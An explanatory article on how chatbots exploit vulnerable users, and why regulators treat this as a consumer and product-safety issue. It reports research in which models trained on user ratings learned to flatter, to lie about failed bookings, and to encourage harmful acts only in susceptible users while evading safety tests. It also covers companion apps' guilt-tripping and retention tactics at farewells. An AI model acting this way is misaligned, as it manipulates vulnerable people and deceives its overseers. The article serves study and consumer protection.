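# Generative AI harms to vulnerable users: how chatbots can exploit people and why consumer regulators treat them as a product safety issue

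## What does it mean for a chatbot to exploit a vulnerable user?

A chatbot is a computer program that people talk to in ordinary language, by typing or speaking. Chatbots date back to the 1960s, but most people first used one after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that eight in ten UK children use chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and that both groups turn to them for companionship.

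Some chatbot users are lonely, ill, grieving or very young. A program that answers at any hour and seems to care can help them, but it can also keep them talking or paying when they would be better off doing something else. Consumer groups and regulators have begun to treat this second possibility as a fault in something a company sells, as they would a dangerous toy or a dishonest sales pitch. Critics often call it exploitation, a word that needs some care because the program itself earns nothing from its users.

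### What is behind the chat window

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations. In training, the developer's computers feed the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust its internal numbers to make the right word a little more probable, repeating this an enormous number of times. To write something new, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and starts again. Claypool (2023), in *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report for the US consumer group Public Citizen, points out that conversation is a genre of writing, like the love letter or the legal brief. A model trained on interviews and online forums can fill in one side of a dialogue as it would complete any other pattern.

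At this stage the model continues text but does not reliably help anyone. Given a question, it may produce five more questions. Developers therefore add preference training. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they like better, and a second model learns to predict their marks. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly with the second model. This makes chatbots polite and usable, but it also favours answers that people approve of, which are not always good for those people.

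The company then adds its own instructions, normally hidden from the user, before the user's first message. These set the chatbot's name, tone and forbidden topics. The company may also store details from earlier conversations and feed them into later ones. Depending on the instructions, the same model can come across as a brisk office helper or a devoted girlfriend.

People respond to chatbots as they would to a person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish anthropomorphism, in which people read human qualities into a machine, from anthropomorphic design, in which makers give the machine a name, a voice or talk of feelings. People need very little of this design to anthropomorphize a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, found that short exposures to it could induce "powerful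 delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Claypool). Modern models produce far better dialogue, and Freire and colleagues argue that knowing it comes from a computer may not stop people from responding as if there were a mind behind it.

### Assistants, companions and toys

A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a chatbot offered for many tasks. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, is designed or marketed as a friend, partner or confidant. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining companion chatbot* that an assistant's session closes once it has answered the question, while a companion keeps a lasting character and continues a relationship from one session to the next.

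In practice, the two types overlap. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) studied a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. According to Futurism's *Intimacy Economy*, only about 6.5 percent of them had gone to a chatbot looking for emotional companionship, and most of the others seem to have found it unintentionally. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined real conversations with AI systems, found users who wrote "memory files" to give the AI a name, anniversaries and a shared past. Most of the attachment in those conversations was to the AI system itself, and a smaller share was to characters that users had made up. The child-protection law that the European Commission proposed in September 2026 covers "general conversational chatbots" as well as companions, according to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026).

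Some toys also contain chatbots. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), an assessment by a US group that rates media for families, describes them as stuffed animals, robots and dolls that connect to the internet and hold spoken conversations with children. They use technology similar to ChatGPT's, and parents may have no way of knowing whose model a toy uses. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, but Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that a consumer group found at least five toys on sale whose makers claimed to use Google's Gemini models.

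### What counts as exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of that person's vulnerability for one's own benefit. Applied to chatbots, this means that a company exploits a user when it gains from the user's weakness at the user's expense. Saying that a chatbot exploited someone is shorthand for a claim about the company that runs it.

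The gain matters because without it the wrong is of another kind. The Encyclopedia compares medical students who endure insults with medical interns who work long hours for low pay. Both groups suffer, but a hospital plausibly gains only from the interns. A chatbot company can gain in subscriptions, in hours of attention or in data. Common Sense Media tested three toys, called Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and found features that encourage a child to bond with the toy. It also found that some toys sold as always-available companions limit free use to 30 hours a month, so that a child's attachment becomes a reason for the parents to pay. (This is evidence about how the makers designed and priced the toys. It does not tell us how many families paid for that reason.)

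User data can be worth money even when a business fails. Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard* that the user chats of Character.AI, a bankrupt companion platform, were up for sale in November 2026, and that the Consumer Federation of America warned that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit them. Bankruptcy does not suggest that a company exploited its users, but it would not by itself clear the company either. On the Encyclopedia's account, someone who takes an unfair benefit has still exploited the other person, even if they then lose money overall.

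"At that person's expense" is the harder part, since many users say their chatbot does them good. The philosopher John Locke imagined a merchant who sells anchors for 100 pounds but charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000. The captain is better off than he would be without the anchor but worse off than if the merchant had treated him fairly, and most philosophers think this is enough for exploitation. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) cites 2024 research in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as contact with a person did. It also cites two critics, Muldoon and Parke, who coined the phrase "cruel companionship" for companions that exploit loneliness through design that maximises engagement. The same product could both relieve loneliness and exploit it. As with the captain, the question is whether the user is worse off than they would be with a companion that gave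 the same comfort without the pressure to keep engaging. Users' contentment cannot settle this, because people can be glad of a deal that exploits them, as the captain presumably was. The same caution applies to the Reddit forum, where only 2.3 percent of posts voiced concern about emotional manipulation by companies.

Three other problems look similar and call for different remedies.

One is plain error, as when Common Sense Media's testers got wrong answers from toys on science and history. A child may come away believing something false, but the maker earns nothing from the mistake. Even a very dangerous answer can be an error in this sense. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys in 2026, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes how a stuffed panda gave a ten-point list of places to find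 knives around the house, which profits nobody. But error and exploitation can overlap. In two of the toys, the safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a maker that earned more from longer conversations would also be steering children towards the failures.

When a chatbot is misused, the victim is usually someone other than the user. For example, a fraudster might use one to draft letters that exploit pensioners. Blocking such requests does not protect a customer whom the company providing the chatbot is exploiting.

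Other harms benefit nobody. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) discusses what happens when a company withdraws a companion that people have become attached to. They may feel real grief, but a company that simply shuts down makes no money from it. If the company offered to bring the companion back for a fee, it would be trying to profit from their grief.

Philosophers disagree about whether exploitation must be intentional. Steiner (2017), in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, argues that it need not be, since exploitation is a form of injustice. Others hold that an exploiter must at least believe that their gain wrongs the other person, or be at fault for not realising it.

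Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that produces longer conversations. Most of the extra hours come from isolated people, who sleep less as a result. Nobody at the company was thinking of these users, and the software has no motives. Claypool makes the same point about deception: a system can leave users with false beliefs without having goals of its own. On Steiner's view, this can be exploitation from the start. On the stricter view, it becomes exploitation once the company knows, or ought to know, that isolated users are losing sleep because of the chatbot. For a company that measures usage closely, the two views probably differ little in practice.

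### Who is vulnerable, and when

The older way to define vulnerability is by lasting traits, such as being a child, being old or having a long-term illness. Laws have long used these categories, and a company can plan for them before a conversation begins. But they miss people such as Locke's captain, who was in trouble that day although he belonged to no vulnerable group.

Contextual vulnerability is a temporary susceptibility to harm that arises from a person's situation and how a system responds to it. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) observe that a person who is not vulnerable in January may become vulnerable by March, after a diagnosis, a divorce or a lost job. They consider four elements together: the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the pattern developing across the exchange, and the setting, which includes the chatbot's memory, its constant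 availability and the company's incentives.

Martin, an invented user, is a 46-year-old electrician with no history of illness. On Monday he asks a general-purpose assistant to check a price quote for a customer, and it calls his pricing excellent. He rolls his eyes, shows the reply to his wife and changes two of the figures.

A man's wife leaves him on Wednesday. At one o'clock on Friday morning, he opens a chatbot he already uses and types that his friends are tired of hearing about it. The chatbot replies warmly, agrees that his friends don't understand, brings up something he wrote in the spring about feeling overlooked, and invites him to go on. He keeps typing until four, reaches the limit on free messages, pays for a subscription so he can continue the conversation, and cancels Saturday's lunch with his sister.

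Martin's account has not changed since Monday, and he is still an adult with no diagnosis. The assistant still tends to agree with him, which he laughed off four days earlier, but its agreement can now affect him more. Whether the company exploited him depends on the details. If he had paid on Monday to get through more quotations, there would be nothing to object to. But on Friday he paid because he was distressed, and replies that set him against his friends helped to keep him there.

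Vulnerability can also develop through the conversations themselves. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* calls such cases "emergent vulnerabilities" and argues that no one can fully specify them in advance. They can be hard to detect from single replies, and none of those Martin received would seem alarming alone. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) argues for studying what users disclose and what chatbots reply as pairs, over many turns. In tests with simulated users, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that risk depended on the combination of the user's vulnerability, the user's intent and the particular chatbot. Because the users were simulated, these tests are better evidence of how chatbots behave than of how often people come to harm.

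Maastricht University's *Digital Vulnerability of the AI-Assisted Consumers* describes a broad version of the contextual idea, in which everyone online is in a state of powerlessness. That may be true, but a category that includes everyone gives a regulator little help in deciding whom to protect first. Xu and colleagues want to keep groups as a starting point, especially for minors. A chatbot may shape what a child expects of friendship before the child can question it, and the conversation may show no sign of this, leaving the child's age as the only warning.

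### Four bodies of law

Several kinds of law could bear on Martin's Friday night, and they do different jobs.

Product safety rules apply before or during sale. They require makers to keep dangerous goods off the market, and they let regulators order warnings, changes or recalls without waiting for a lawsuit.

Consumer protection law governs how companies treat their customers, including what they advertise and how they get people to pay. Its main enforcers in the United States are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal agency, and the state attorneys general, each state's chief legal officer.

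Product liability compensates people after an injury. If Martin had been seriously harmed, he or his family could sue the company, and they would generally have to show that a defect in the product caused the harm.

Authorities use competition law against companies that agree not to compete or that abuse a dominant position, and to block some mergers. It affects Martin indirectly, because he can leave an assistant that treats him badly only if there is a better one to switch to.

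## How does training teach a chatbot to exploit people?

Preference training rewards a chatbot for answers people approve of, whether or not those answers are good for them. The usual result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. In experiments, researchers have also produced a worse result, in which models behave well with nearly everyone but badly with the few users who reward bad behavior.

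### From ratings to behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. Once a model can continue text, the company trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own answers with a set of reward signals and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets, which matters when users prefer an incorrect answer.

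*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that users' ratings appeal to companies because they are free, whereas professional raters must be paid, and because satisfied users are good for business. But a thumbs-up only records how someone felt about an answer when they read it. People like to hear that they are right, and they rate advice before living with its consequences. They also can't see everything the chatbot did, so it can get the same thumbs-up for falsely saying it has booked a flight as for actually booking one.

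Suppose Martin, the electrician whose wife had left him, gives a thumbs-up to the reply agreeing that his friends don't understand. This adds one more success to the training data, which don't show that he cancelled lunch with his sister.

Some evidence of this gap comes from real users. *Who's in Charge?* found that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave thumbs-ups at an above-average rate to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. The paper also tested one of the models that stand in for human raters during preference training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

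### The experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested how far training on user ratings could change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved acceptably in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

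Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. When asked about politics, it learned to endorse even extreme views. When users were considering something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. In a therapy scenario, when users felt tempted by drugs, violence or theft, it learned to encourage them to give in.

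In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is implausible for people seeking therapy. The researchers therefore changed the therapy scenario so that only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning a harmful answer could win their approval. Each conversation included a description of the user, which for gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the other 98% sound advice. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

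They then ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as it had before the training. General-purpose tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so they were unlikely to detect it.

Two attempted fixes also went partly wrong. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario but improved the chatbot's test scores, making it look safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking scenario, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead nudged users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

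No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers call one of their scenarios unrealistic. But they saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma models, including one about three times as large. The experiment is good evidence that training on ratings can produce targeting, but it is not evidence that any company's chatbot does this today.

### Why 2% is enough

In a hypothetical example, an honest reply earns approval from 70% of all users. A harmful, flattering reply earns approval from 95% of the 2% of users who are susceptible to it, but from only 40% of everyone else, many of whom find it creepy or useless.

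| What the chatbot does | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters everyone | 95% | 40% | 41.1% |
| Is honest with everyone | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |
| Flatters only the susceptible | 95% | 70% | 70.5% |

Each average weights the two groups by their size. For the last row, 0.02 × 95 plus 0.98 × 70 gives 70.5. Targeting susceptible people therefore scores half a percentage point higher than honesty, and training moves the model towards whatever scores higher. Over a million conversations, the chatbot gains 5,000 extra thumbs-ups by giving 20,000 susceptible people a harmful reply. Flattering everyone scores badly, so a developer who worried only about that policy would wrongly conclude that ratings keep the chatbot honest.

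A real model would sometimes misjudge who is susceptible. With these numbers, flattering a susceptible user adds 25 points of approval, and flattering anyone else loses 30. Targeting therefore increases total approval once more than about 55% of the users the model flatters are susceptible. If the model cannot tell users apart, honest answers earn much more approval. A feature such as memory, which helps a chatbot suit its answers to each person, can therefore also make targeting earn more approval than honesty.

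Suppose the company checks its chatbot by reading 100 conversations picked at random, each with a different user. The chance that none of them involves a susceptible user is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. The company would have to read 228 conversations to bring that chance below 1%. Even then, reviewers would have to recognise a handful of bad conversations among more than 200 good ones. A fixed list of test questions could do worse than random reading, since it might contain nothing that a susceptible user would write.

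### Do bigger models behave better?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the same scenarios and trained 11 models, the largest nearly 30 times the size of the smallest. Half of their simulated users were gameable. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy scenario but more in the scenarios about politics and everyday advice.

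The researchers changed the advice scenario step by step to find out why. In the therapy scenario, the model's instructions cast it as a therapist and described the user as vulnerable, which seems to have made larger models cautious. In the advice scenario, the main clue was how much the user's message sounded like a plea for approval. Larger models detected this tone better, and training then taught them to exploit it. One trained model told an aspiring fashion model who was thinking of smoking to stay thin, "I think you'd be a fool not to try". When a stressed new parent asked about smoking in a more cautious tone, the same model suggested seeing a doctor and trying relaxation techniques.

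This is bad for people like Martin, because his account doesn't label him as vulnerable and his tone may be the only clue.

Safety training did help. Two mid-sized models without it became about as exploitative in the therapy scenario as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. But Eshuijs and colleagues could not reliably tell in advance which models would become exploitative. Several that behaved identically at the start differed widely by the end, and most existing safety tests failed to predict the outcome, though a sycophancy test did predict it in the advice scenario. These users were also simulated, and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

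### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case that involved real users, although nothing in its accounts suggests that the model targeted particular users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal.

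Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The company relied on the users' ratings despite the testers' unease.

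Besides flattering users, the released model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI, which raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back releases over problems of this kind, even when users' ratings are good.

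OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. It is easier to explain why the checks failed. The trial and the new reward signal both measured what users liked, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too agreeable.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Ratings would correct the problem if people noticed flattery and disliked it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether people do.

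They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a poster who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

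Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot set either to side with them or not to.

In the live chats, people who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the other participants did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for feeling in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

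Participants also rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Making the replies warmer or more neutral in tone did not change the effect on their judgement, and neither did telling them that a reply came from an AI. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they intended to do after a single conversation, and did not follow up to see whether friendships suffered. They also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Either way, participants gave the better rating to the reply that served the relationship worse, so this makes little difference for training.

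People may also fail to notice sycophancy. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them in five ways. Participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic turns, yet they followed the chatbot's recommendation in 77% of those cases, a higher rate than for any other kind of manipulation.

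### Is preference training really to blame?

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference training. Two papers from late 2026 complicate this.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small models, using copies their developers had published from each stage of training. Before preference training, at the end of the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. For example, Tülu 3's score on a test of flattery in personal advice rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during the imitation stage, then fell to 73.7% after preference training.

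However, the imitation stage may also reflect other people's preferences, because many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. They also used the kind of general tests that missed the targeting in the Williams experiment, and their three models learned from fixed collections of compared answers rather than repeated rounds of ratings from their own users. So models can pick up most of their everyday flattery from example answers and still become worse when trained on live ratings. The finding by Yang and colleagues suggests that responsibility lies more with developers, who choose the examples, than with users' taste for praise.

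Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three collections of human preference ratings in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They found only a weak preference for agreement, much of it in cases where the user was right. The exception was Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two answers. When a user made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won more often, by a margin of 23 percentage points. In a collection rated by annotators in five countries, the less agreeable answer to such claims won slightly more often. The results seem to depend a good deal on who rates the answers and what the developer asks of them.

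Developers now often use another model to score a chatbot's answers, which can introduce sycophancy in a different way. The Meta team asked a model to write scoring rules for pleasant-sounding values. Its rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training a small model on 20 such sets of rules produced unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for rules that favoured the opposite values. The effect was modest, and the team had picked the values most likely to show it.

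Personal information had a larger effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, all 14 models they tested wrongly agreed more often. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The profiles and questions were artificial, so these figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

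### How sycophantic are current models?

How much chatbots favor the user's view depends on the test. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. All of them gave more reasons for the user's position than against it, and newer models were neither better nor worse than older ones. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the view the user seems to hold. It tested 18 models, and scores among the leading ones ranged from essentially zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

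These results can both be right. A chatbot may keep its estimate of a fact steady while still saying more in favour of someone's plan to quit their job. Small choices in a test also change the outcome. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user asked a question instead of asserting something. It also notes that researchers usually don't check the AI judges in such tests against human opinion. Scores from different tests are therefore hard to compare, and rankings within one test are more informative.

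Those rankings suggest that developers can greatly reduce sycophancy. On Meta's questions, without any user profile, the rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% in the best model to 47.88% in the worst. But every model in *Pander Score*, including the best, went along with doubtful claims much more readily when the user gave it an instruction than in ordinary conversation.

Reducing a model's sycophancy need not make it much less capable. In each of three models, Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy and weakened it while the model was answering. In OLMo 3, sycophancy fell from 27 to 16 on a 100-point scale, while coherence fell only from 92.5 to 90.8. The other two models improved less clearly, and the trial used only 20 prompts.

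A developer can also overcorrect for sycophancy. A chatbot that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score on Meta's main measure, which counts only unwarranted agreement, but it would be useless to people who are right. The commercial cost may matter more, because participants in the *Science* experiments rated the less flattering chatbot lower and were less inclined to return to it. A company that reduces sycophancy therefore risks losing customers to one that does not.

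## Which design features hold users against their interests?

Companies used dark patterns long before chatbots. These are designs that steer users into choices that serve the company against the users' own interests. A website might tick the box for a paid extra in advance, or label the button for refusing an offer "No, I like paying full price". A chatbot can do the same with an ordinary sentence, for example by telling users how lonely it will be when they leave.

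### What changes when the interface is a conversation

A chatbot's dark patterns are harder for a regulator to document than a ticked box, which looks the same to every visitor and can be captured in a screenshot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a chatbot produces these patterns during the conversation, can fit them to the user, and mixes them with real help. The reply that reminded Martin, the electrician, of feeling overlooked in the spring would have meant nothing to anyone else, and if he had objected, the next reply would have addressed his objection. An inspector who opened the same chatbot the next morning would have seen a different conversation.

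These features can arise without anyone planning them. For example, a model trained on novels and forum posts can play a clingy lover without being instructed to. Some researchers therefore define dark patterns by whether they benefit the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. This definition works for measuring what users face, but it leaves open who is to blame.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure dark patterns in the models themselves. They wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of dark pattern and tested them on 14 models from five companies. On average, 48% of answers contained the pattern the prompt was meant to provoke. Three of the 14 models also judged the answers, and Google's found less brand bias in Google's own models than the other two did.

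| Category | What the judges looked for | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% |
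| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The 48% rate comes from prompts meant to provoke manipulation, so it does not show how often ordinary replies are manipulative. It also averages very different behaviors, and only user retention and anthropomorphization have much to do with keeping users. Even the retention score measures friendly talk, not whether anyone stayed longer. The newest models tested date from 2024, and the researchers could not test the hidden instructions that companies add to their products.

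The average rate of dark patterns ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and models from the same company tended to have similar rates. This suggests that developers' choices affect how often dark patterns appear.

### Claimed feelings

Anthropomorphic design becomes a way of holding users when the chatbot's supposed feelings depend on the user's staying.

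In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five of the most popular companion apps on Android: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, they followed a script in each app to sign up, try the free features, then buy and cancel a subscription. Two researchers independently marked up the recordings of each app's free and paid features. The team counted 276 dark patterns and 171 human-like features across the five apps, and every app had many of both.

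Of the human-like features, 61 implied that the character had inner states such as emotions or hunger, and 46 presented it as able to act in the physical world, for example by going out for coffee. At least 67 were in the app's screens and menus rather than in the chat. Replika has a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Someone had to decide to build that diary, whereas a company can plausibly say that a needy reply was an accident of the model.

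Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied how such claims affect people who are already attached. They spent about an hour each interviewing 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of the participants also shared excerpts from their chats. Most had used companion apps, while others had formed the relationship with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT.

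One woman said that when she told her AI companion each morning that she loved it, it kept asking whether she really did. A man using ChatGPT as a companion wrote that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that his tiredness had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He then asked what was making it worry, so a single reply had moved him from talking about his own tiredness to looking after the chatbot.

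Chen and Hiniker interviewed too few people to show how common this is. They recruited through online forums and approached some people who had posted publicly about their companions, so their interviewees were probably more involved than most users.

### What apps say when users say goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving, which they don't do with a website. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three collections of real conversations and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of them. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half among some of the longest conversations. A farewell gives an app a clear signal that a user, often a heavily engaged one, is about to leave.

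The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond to that signal. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges of small talk, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two people classified the replies.

Five of the six apps used emotional manipulation in 37.4% of their replies. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, Flourish, never used it.

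The manipulative replies used six tactics. The most common, used in about a third of them, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something the user would miss by leaving (16%) or described physically holding the user back (13%). A few ignored the goodbye (3%). The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

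Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay, but it is hard to establish why from a single example. It presents itself as a wellness app, its owner is a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), and at the time it sold no premium extras. Any of these might explain the difference, as might its model or its instructions. The choice of characters could also have affected the rates on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, where the researchers picked popular characters at random.

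### Do the tactics work?

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults to test whether such replies keep people talking. Each participant talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, then had to send a farewell. Jessie gave either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

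In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults only read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, and the neutral version was slightly different. They then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Wording or content | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
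| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

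All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported an increase of up to 14-fold, which is correct for the number of messages but makes the effect sound larger than it is. People who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages, so even three or four is a large multiple. The most effective tactic kept people about 80 seconds longer. A single delay of that length does little harm, but users of a companion chatbot may say goodbye every day.

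The last column helps predict which tactics companies will keep. Begging and restraint made people want to leave the app for good, so a company that cares about its reputation has a reason to remove them. The promise of "one more thing" held people longest and did not significantly increase their wish to quit, their readiness to warn others or their belief that the company deserved to be sued. A company that tested all five tactics and kept what worked best would probably choose this one.

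### Curiosity, anger and good manners

The researchers also asked participants how Jessie's reply had made them feel, then tested statistically which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity explained why people stayed for "one more thing". Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick, angry reply. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect.

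The absence of guilt is a little surprising because so many of the replies seem written to cause it. De Freitas and colleagues think 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot may be too short for guilt to develop. Guilt could matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, but the experiment could not test this.

Appeals to curiosity, by contrast, work without a relationship between the user and the chatbot. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the promise of one more thing was as effective at keeping users in the conversation after five minutes as after 15.

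The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered a manipulative goodbye. About three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Many stayed courteous even when Jessie's message described grabbing their arm, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. Others were less patient ("weirdo..."). Many people evidently feel that they can't leave a conversation without replying, even when they are talking to software, and each polite reply gives the chatbot another chance to keep them talking.

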